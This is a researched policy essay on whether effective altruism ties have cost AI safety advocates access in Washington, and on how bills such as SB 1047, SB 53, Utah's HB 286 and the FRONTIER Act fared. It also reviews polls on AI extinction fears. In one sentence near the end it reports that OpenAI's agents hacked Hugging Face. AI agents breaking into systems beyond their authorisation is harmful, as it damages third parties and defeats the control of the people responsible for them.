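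Several things had changed in Anthropic's favor, though none depended on a better opinion of effective altruism. One official said every agency except the Department of War wanted to use the company's technology. Anthropic had hired consultants from Trump's circle to help reach a political settlement, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*. David Sacks, the White House's most persistent critic of the company, had given up his post as AI adviser in March (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*), though he stayed on as co-chair of the president's science and technology council.

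The meeting is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that AI safety advocates in general still have access to officials. A U.S. official hostile to Anthropic complained that the company was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government," and a think tank whose staff share Amodei's fears has nothing comparable to offer.

Relations broke down again in June, and the officials involved explained why. *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post story carried by The Spokesman-Review, reports that the administration had approved 111 organizations for early access to the full Mythos model. Officials then learned that about 50 more had received it, including a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. When Amazon warned officials of a security flaw in Anthropic's newest model, they asked Trump to authorize export controls.

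This version comes from two unnamed officials. A person close to Anthropic disputed parts of it, saying the company had not withheld any partner's name. Still, a list of customers would be an oddly specific pretext for punishing effective altruists. Officials also kept talking to the company. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Politico report that the head of the Commerce Department's AI testing center was behind talks with senior Anthropic executives on restoring access to the models. One official told the Post that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had issued the controls, was presenting himself as Anthropic's friend.

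### The director who lasted a few days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead that testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department then gave the job to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

The accounts of what happened to Burns don't match. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes a department official who thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. By that account, Burns was still going through onboarding. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The department gave no reason,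 so the Post's explanation is the only one available, and it fits the timing. Mitchell's story appeared six days after Wiles met Amodei, when the government was still in court with Anthropic.

If the Post is right, this is a real loss, caused by Burns's employment at Anthropic, a company the Pentagon had blacklisted. An Anthropic engineer with no interest in effective altruism would presumably have had the same trouble, and nothing in these reports suggests that anyone asked Burns what he thought of the movement.

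His successor, Fall, did not last in the job either, resigning after about three months without a public explanation. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the center still had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Advocates who had good contacts at the center in 2024 may have few left, whatever the new leadership thinks of them.

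Turnover on this scale makes individual departures hard to interpret. Political Wire's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired by Biden* (2025) quotes a report on AI specialists who had helped agencies shorten waits at Social Security, simplify tax filing and track veterans' medical care. The new administration quickly pushed most of them out. People with EA ties who lost federal AI jobs in those months did so alongside colleagues without them. Showing that the ties mattered would require evidence that people who had them left at a higher rate.

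### Opposition to Paul Christiano

The reported objections to Christiano in 2024 were explicitly about effective altruism. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* cited at least two anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the situation, who said that NIST employees and scientists had threatened to resign if he joined the agency's new AI Safety Institute. The employees feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source said that officials had rushed the hire through in secret, and the order reportedly came from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

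It is unclear from the story whether its sources worked at NIST, and it names nobody who threatened to leave. The only named source on the appointment, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers that President Biden had ordered. But he understood why scientists used to rigorous measurement would be nervous about a program to evaluate "hypothetical risks," and he hoped Raimondo would reconsider if some of her best people left over the appointment. A scientist could share that worry without objecting to effective altruism. Members of the House Science Committee had raised much the same concern about the field's methods three months earlier.

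Raimondo appointed Christiano anyway in April. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quotes the announcement, which described him and the other new leaders as "the best in their fields." The best-known attempt to keep someone out of a federal post over EA ties therefore failed, probably because Raimondo was building an institute to study the dangers Christiano worries about. A Commerce secretary who thought those dangers imaginary could easily have used his EA ties as an excuse to drop him.

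### The Center for AI Policy's 406 meetings

The most detailed account from a named source is that of Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy until it closed for lack of money in 2025. His account is useful because he says he has been a rationalist and an effective altruist for 15 years, and his group was open about its worries about catastrophe.

The center had 406 congressional meetings between its launch in June 2023 and May 2025, or about 18 a month. Green-Lowe says its lobbyists met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. At that rate, 406 meetings over almost eight quarters would cover about 50 offices, roughly a tenth of the number of members of Congress, so his claim can be true only if very few people are responsible for AI policy.

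He concedes that meetings alone prove little, since even the most unwelcome advocacy group can usually see a junior aide once or twice. It is easier for an office to humor such a group than to insult it. What offices did afterward is better evidence:

- Three offices accepted the center's edits to draft bills. The changes included stronger powers for a safety office and protection for the financial independence of its officials.
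- Several offices invited proposals for the annual defense and spending bills, and the center submitted fifteen.
- Three sponsors of bills quoted its endorsement in their press releases.

Green-Lowe wouldn't identify the offices that took his edits, because it would breach Washington etiquette, so nobody else can confirm them. None of those bills became law. The endorsements are easier to check. The Center for AI Policy's *Bill Endorsements* lists bills whose sponsors had published the center's support, including a whistleblower bill by Chuck Grassley, a senior Republican senator, and a bill by Yadira Caraveo, a Colorado Democrat. The center's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* reports that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, joined congressional aides at an exhibition where teams from 14 universities demonstrated AI's dangers.

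When the center's staff raised a ban or pause on research into superintelligence, they got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting." But when they proposed mandatory security audits, aides invited them back to meet more senior colleagues. Since the same group got both reactions, the aides must have been responding to the proposals rather than to the group's ties. Aides also wanted to know what other groups thought of a proposal, because most offices will only back a bill that has a chance of passing.

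The aides may not have known about Green-Lowe's beliefs, though. Those who met his three government relations specialists would have seen them as former colleagues, since each had at least ten years' experience on Capitol Hill and one had been legislative director for a Republican congressman.

Green-Lowe was also asking for donations when he wrote this, so he had a reason to describe the reception warmly. His account stops in May 2025. He believed by then that reporters had lost their "unhealthy interest" in who funded the movement, but within six months Sacks was denouncing the "Doomer Industrial Complex." The center closed too early to find out whether the same offices would have kept inviting it back.

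### Meetings nobody asked for

Advocates can also lack access because they never sought it. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Akash Wasil recalls that the vast majority of the other people he asked who worked on AI governance had never spoken to a congressional staffer. He thought the field put too much into research and too little into talking to policymakers, and predicted that its members would overestimate how hard such outreach is. If he was right, some of them may have blamed hostility in Washington for their lack of invitations when they hadn't tried to get any.

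Former officials have also been willing to join a group that critics attack for its EA funding. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* announces a Frontier Security Institute whose staff includes Jeremy Pelter, a former acting Commerce secretary, and a retired naval officer who had worked for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They would presumably not have joined if they expected to lose access to their old offices as a result. But organizations also hire former officials when they have trouble getting access, so the appointments don't show that the center gets the meetings it wants.

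The early Horizon fellows' record of staying in policy jobs is better evidence, since Politico's articles had made their funding well known in Washington.

### Why refusals leave little trace

Congressional offices rarely explain why they turn down a meeting. An aide who ignores an email may dislike effective altruists, oppose AI regulation or be too busy to reply, and the sender can't tell which. An advocate who already believes the label is hurting him will tend to blame it for every unanswered message. Blaming the label is also more comfortable than admitting that a proposal was weak or a lobbyist unprepared. Green-Lowe is a partial exception, since he blamed his group's failure on its funders rather than on a hostile Congress.

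Groups that have lost access have reasons to hide it. Donors may stop funding lobbyists who can't get appointments, and other offices may stop meeting with them too. Safety groups told Zeff in October 2025 that the accusations from Sacks and OpenAI were Silicon Valley's latest attempt to intimidate its critics. A group that feels intimidated is unlikely to say publicly which offices have stopped responding to it.

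Critics of effective altruism can be reluctant to speak publicly. Some Washington policy experts whom VentureBeat interviewed in January 2024 knew about effective altruists' influence but seemed more interested in coexisting with them than in criticizing them on the record. Some officials may therefore have avoided people with EA ties for years without telling a reporter or the people they avoided.

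Witness lists are less open to these problems, because congressional committees publish them whether or not anyone wants to talk. A researcher could compare how often people from EA-funded groups testified on AI before and after Politico's first article in October 2023. The comparison would need to adjust for who ran the committees, because Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025 and a new chairman usually calls different witnesses, even when nobody has attacked the old ones.

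## Have the ties changed laws or public opinion?

No AI safety bill is known to have failed because its supporters had ties to effective altruism. California's governor vetoed the bill that opponents most often linked to the movement, but industry pressure explains the veto at least as well, and a year later he signed a lighter bill by the same senator. The Trump administration has fought state AI laws whether or not they had ties to the movement. Most Americans worry about AI and want it regulated, but nobody has measured how the attacks on effective altruism affected those views.

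### The main decisions

A bill failed because of its backers' ties to effective altruism only if someone whose choice decided the outcome would have chosen differently without those ties. Nobody can rerun a vote, so the evidence has to come from the reasons decision-makers gave and from comparisons with similar bills whose backers had different ties.

| Decision | Did opponents of regulation use the EA label? | Outcome | Strongest other explanation |
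|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Yes, often | Passed, then vetoed | Opposition from AI companies, investors and senior Democrats |
| Senate vote on a ten-year ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | No prominent example known | Ban removed, 99 to 1 | States run by both parties wanted to keep their laws |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Indirectly: a White House adviser blamed an "AI safety industrial complex" | Signed | Lighter duties than SB 1047 |
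| New York's RAISE Act, 2025–26 | Yes, mainly during its sponsor's run for Congress | Signed, then weakened by amendment | Public support for a law, industry pressure to soften it |
| Utah's HB 286, 2026 | Not in the published wording of the White House's objection | Set aside without a final vote | White House opposition to state AI laws in general |
| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | No prominent example known | Became law | California and New York had gone first |
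| White House accord, September 29, 2026 | Yes, by Pentagon officials that month | Companies, including Anthropic, accepted voluntary measures | The administration already preferred voluntary measures |
| Federal law overriding state AI rules, as of December 2026 | Yes, by David Sacks and others | None enacted | Opposition from states, unions and most Democrats |

Counting wins and losses in this table won't show whether the label helps opponents win. Opponents use it when they can find a tie to effective altruism, and the groups with the clearest ties tend to back the strictest bills, which would face more resistance no matter who wrote them.

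### How SB 1047 failed

Opponents brought up effective altruism while SB 1047 was still before the legislature. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, Dean Ball presented Wiener as defending "effective altruists' position" despite overwhelming resistance. Ball also had objections that didn't depend on the label. He argued that the bill would let unelected officials write vague safety guidelines and would make developers liable for crimes that other people committed with their models. The label did not stop the bill in the Senate, which gave it final approval on August 29.

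The decision then fell to Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill. His office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) begins its argument by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The Hill quotes Newsom's main objection, that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. Neither argument concerns who wrote the bill. Newsom was not against regulating AI in general, and he signed 17 AI bills that month, according to From the New World, a newsletter whose author ran a group opposed to SB 1047. The newsletter also listed the Center for AI Safety's links to Sam Bankman-Fried, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn just below the news of the veto.

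Newsom's stated reasons for the veto may not be his real ones, so the pressure on him matters too. Pluribus News reported that opponents counted in a Senate analysis outnumbered supporters by more than three to one. They included AI companies, trade groups, venture capital firms, members of Congress and the mayor of San Francisco. OpenAI warned that companies might leave the state, Fortune (2024) reported. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* adds that Andreessen Horowitz had hired a lobbyist close to Newsom, and that the investor Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor, reportedly lobbied hard to kill the bill. Transformer was angry about the veto and had a strong motive to blame donors. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that also supported the bill, thought Andreessen Horowitz was the loudest of several major opponents but perhaps not the most influential.

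All of these opponents had reasons to fight new liability for AI developers that had nothing to do with effective altruism. The "doomer" label may still have helped them by making the bill easier to dismiss. Wiener told KQED that the dangers he had in mind, such as someone using AI to shut down the electric grid, were "not science fiction at all." That suggests the label had reached people he needed to persuade, though it doesn't show that Newsom was one of them.

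SB 53 was nearly a second test of whether the ties mattered, because it had the same author as SB 1047 and went to the same governor, but the Center for AI Safety wasn't a sponsor. However, SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's toughest provisions, including a state board to oversee advanced models and a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, which is described in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Because the sponsors and the contents both changed, comparing the bills can't separate their effects. But Encode, which has received money from Tallinn's fund, sponsored both bills, so Newsom probably didn't object to EA money as such.

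### How the moratorium failed

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from the budget bill a provision meant to keep states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. States that enforced them anyway would have lost federal funding. The provision came from Senator Ted Cruz, who had spent part of the previous year investigating donor-funded AI staff. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, recounts that Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, offered the amendment to remove it.

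The proposal for a federal AI law that Blackburn released the following March reflects her concerns. According to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026), it included protections for children online, liability for companies that copy a person's voice or face without permission, and audits for political bias. None of these came from effective altruism. Having a conservative senator carry the amendment would have made it harder for opponents to blame it on doomers.

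The Senate was less united than the vote made it look. By September Cruz was calling his idea "not at all dead." Later that year House Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill, but that attempt also failed.

The vote is also weak evidence about bills that do have EA ties. Cruz's provision would have blocked state AI laws of every kind, and in July 2025 hardly any of them dealt with catastrophic risk. Newsom hadn't yet signed SB 53, and the RAISE Act still needed the New York governor's signature. Effective altruists also opposed the provision, but senators were protecting laws that mattered to their own states.

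### A Republican's bill in Utah

Utah's HB 286 is a better comparison because Doug Fiefia, the former Google manager who wrote it, was a Republican and argued for it mainly as a way to protect children. He borrowed California's thresholds for which companies the bill would cover. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety and child protection plans and report incidents to the state, and it would have given legal protection to employees who raised concerns. On the House floor, Fiefia told the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent.

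On February 12, 2026, the White House sent Utah's leaders a one-page memo opposing the state's AI regulation bill. The White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda," according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). It gave no legal reason in the memo. The bill's Senate sponsor said the White House had raised national security concerns but didn't explain them when reporters asked, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). The House majority leader then moved to set the bill aside, and it never got a final vote.

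The administration worked to stop HB 286, a bill much like SB 53, even though a conservative had written it with children in mind. This is the best evidence that the administration would have opposed such bills even without an association with effective altruism. But HB 286 is an imperfect control because it also required companies to review "catastrophic risks," and officials who recognized its California model may have assumed that the same people were behind both bills.

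Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring, housing, credit and health care was even further from effective altruism. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over it, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The law's opponents didn't need to mention effective altruists. Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, recalls that Sacks called state laws against algorithmic discrimination "ideological meddling" and that the president had issued an order against "woke AI." The administration opposed both kinds of law but chose a label to fit each one.

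Smith criticizes the administration's approach and attributes it to a belief that markets are fair, regulation is interference, and AI will advance whatever governments do. Someone with that belief would oppose HB 286, Colorado's law and SB 1047 for the same reason.

### The accord and the fight in Congress

Two weeks after the Pentagon began posting against effective altruism, Trump reached a safety agreement with the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, the campaign's main target. El Balad, an Egyptian news site, describes the measures as voluntary and says they include independent evaluation of AI models and regular meetings on best practices, with no new binding federal rules. Amodei had called for outside evaluators on September 12, so the agreement included both his company and a weak version of his idea despite the attacks. He didn't get a legal obligation, but the administration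 had been resisting those since long before September.

The White House has tried to override state AI laws, but Congress has not passed a statute that does so. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

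The most serious attempt at a bipartisan law began in June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a 269-page draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. In return, the largest developers would have faced independent audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two technology trade groups supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO and consumer advocates criticized the freeze. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft could not even serve as a basis for productive dialogue.

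Obernolte and Trahan then split up the draft. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, would bar states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Groups with EA ties had spent years asking states to adopt those duties, so the bill threatened their work much more directly than Cruz's moratorium had. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan proposed letting states keep any law stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not accepted her changes by December 1, and Congress had passed neither preemption nor a federal safety law.

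The election explains that shift without reference to the EA label. Events that fall also provide some evidence that the label had not frightened Republicans outside the administration. On September 16, in the middle of the Pentagon's campaign, Gehrke reported that Republican governors were joining Democratic ones in asking for federal guardrails (*As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*, 2026). Utah's Spencer Cox wanted mandatory safety reports and whistleblower protections, much of what HB 286 would have required. In November, members of both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). It had more than two dozen members, and one of its three co-chairs was a Texas Republican.

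### What Americans say about the risk

The share of Americans who fear that AI could end humanity depends heavily on what pollsters ask. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll from before the September attacks. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives details of the Politico poll, which the London firm Public First conducted. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* cover two later polls.

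| Poll | Dates and sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | May 29–June 3, 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico | September 13–15, 2026; 2,064 adults online | How much risk AI poses of destroying humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac | Released September 30, 2026; adults nationwide | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
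| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | October 2026; adults nationwide | Risk of human extinction from AI's growth | 33% high |

The headline numbers for fear rise from 27% to 63% to 73% and then fall to 33% within five months, almost entirely because the pollsters worded their questions differently. A person who sees a moderate risk counts toward Politico's 63% but would probably tell the other pollsters that extinction is not likely and that the risk is not high.

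Republicans worry less than Democrats about AI destroying humanity, but a large share of them are worried. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* gives Politico's figures as 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Harris voters. In the ABC poll, 24% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction.

Support for regulation is even broader. Quinnipiac found that 86% favor requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, while 9% are opposed. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI is developing too fast, including about half of Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). A majority already supported regulation in September 2023, when a YouGov survey of 1,118 people found that 63% of voters wanted it to actively prevent AI smarter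 than humans, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. The think tank that paid for the survey has campaigned for such rules.

Preemption of state AI laws is unpopular, but few people want the states to take the lead on regulation. An opinion article, Mint's *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos*, cites a 2025 poll in which 57% of voters opposed blocking state AI laws and 19% supported it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 52% of 1,330 adults said the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI, and 15% said the states should. These results are compatible, since people can want the federal government to lead and still oppose blocking state laws before it has decided what to do.

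The administration's argument about China is also popular, and officials could make it without mentioning effective altruists. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults on September 16–18, found that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China, and that very few want to stop developing it altogether.

For a long time lawmakers could also ignore these opinions with little political risk. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues, and nearly everyone who thought extinction was likely ranked other issues higher. By November, more than half of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. Because the question combined the two subjects, that majority may include voters who were angry about noise and electricity bills but had no opinion about extinction.

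### Did the attacks change anyone's mind?

Nolan and Forlini wrote in late September that sentiment against AI seemed to have grown since the administration began its campaign, and cited the Politico poll. But that poll can't show the campaign's effect, because its interviews ended on September 15, just as the Pentagon's first post was appearing. Most respondents had answered before there was much of a campaign to react to.

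Polls that repeat the same questions show less change than the headlines suggest. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults over the four days to September 20, 39% said AI was hurting society, up from 36% in August (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). A three-point change between samples of about that size could be due to chance. Quinnipiac found little change since March in the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had already cooled that year, after two years of improvement.

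Even a clear rise in concern wouldn't show that the attacks had failed. The attacks came two months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and just as the heads of leading AI companies called for a slower pace. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about those calls. Suppose these events raised the share of worried people by 10 points in both parties, while the attacks lowered it by 4 points among Republicans. Pollsters would find worry up 10 points among Democrats and 6 among Republicans, and the rise in both parties would hide the attacks' effect.

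A pollster could look for this by asking the same questions before and after September and comparing the change in each party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center is well placed to do so because it asked its core AI questions in February–March and again in June–July, and its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports both waves by party. A third wave would still be too small to detect a modest effect. The first wave had 519 Republicans and 646 Democrats, and with groups of that size, the two parties' changes would have to differ by about eight points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Republicans might also have changed their views because Trump called the danger a hoax, whether or not they had heard of effective altruism.

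Nobody seems to have published a poll on awareness of effective altruism since the attacks began, and Rethink Priorities' survey from early 2025 is too old to show whether the attacks made the movement better known. The closest recent evidence concerns a related charge, that warnings about AI are a form of marketing. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought AI executives sincerely believed their warnings, while 26% thought the executives were trying to make their products seem more powerful. But the question was about executives who sell AI, and people might judge a researcher at a nonprofit quite differently.

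### Large in one branch, or small everywhere?

Two explanations fit most of this record. The first is that the association has been very damaging, but only with the executive branch under Trump. Legislatures in California, New York and Illinois passed safety laws anyway, Republican governors asked for guardrails, and members of both parties joined a safety caucus. Only the administration made effective altruism an official enemy, and the president can block federal legislation.

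Under the second explanation, the ties do little political damage anywhere, because industry money and a dislike of regulation would have produced the same opposition without them. The administration had already committed to deregulation in its July 2025 AI plan, months before Sacks's attacks on Anthropic. The companies and investors who fought SB 1047 were protecting their businesses.

Telling whether the ties caused officials' opposition requires comparing how the same officials responded to similar proposals from people with and without the ties. On state laws, this comparison suggests that officials would have opposed the proposals anyway. The White House opposed a Republican's child-safety bill in Utah and a discrimination law in Colorado about as firmly as it opposed anything from California.

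The first explanation is harder to rule out in Congress. A Republican who privately favored audits may have decided not to sponsor them after seeing officials call audit supporters a death cult. If nobody introduced a bill, there is no vote or veto message to examine. The House caucus suggests that not every member was afraid, but its two dozen members, out of 435, could include most of those who weren't.

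The FRONTIER Act could provide a clearer test in 2027 of whether the ties affect legislation. Its requirements resemble those that Anthropic and AI safety groups have asked for, but a Republican helped write it. If Trump signed a version with mandatory audits because Obernolte brought it to him, after rejecting similar rules when Amodei proposed them, that would suggest the ties had hurt the earlier proposal. If he vetoed it despite Republican support, he would more likely be objecting to the rules themselves.
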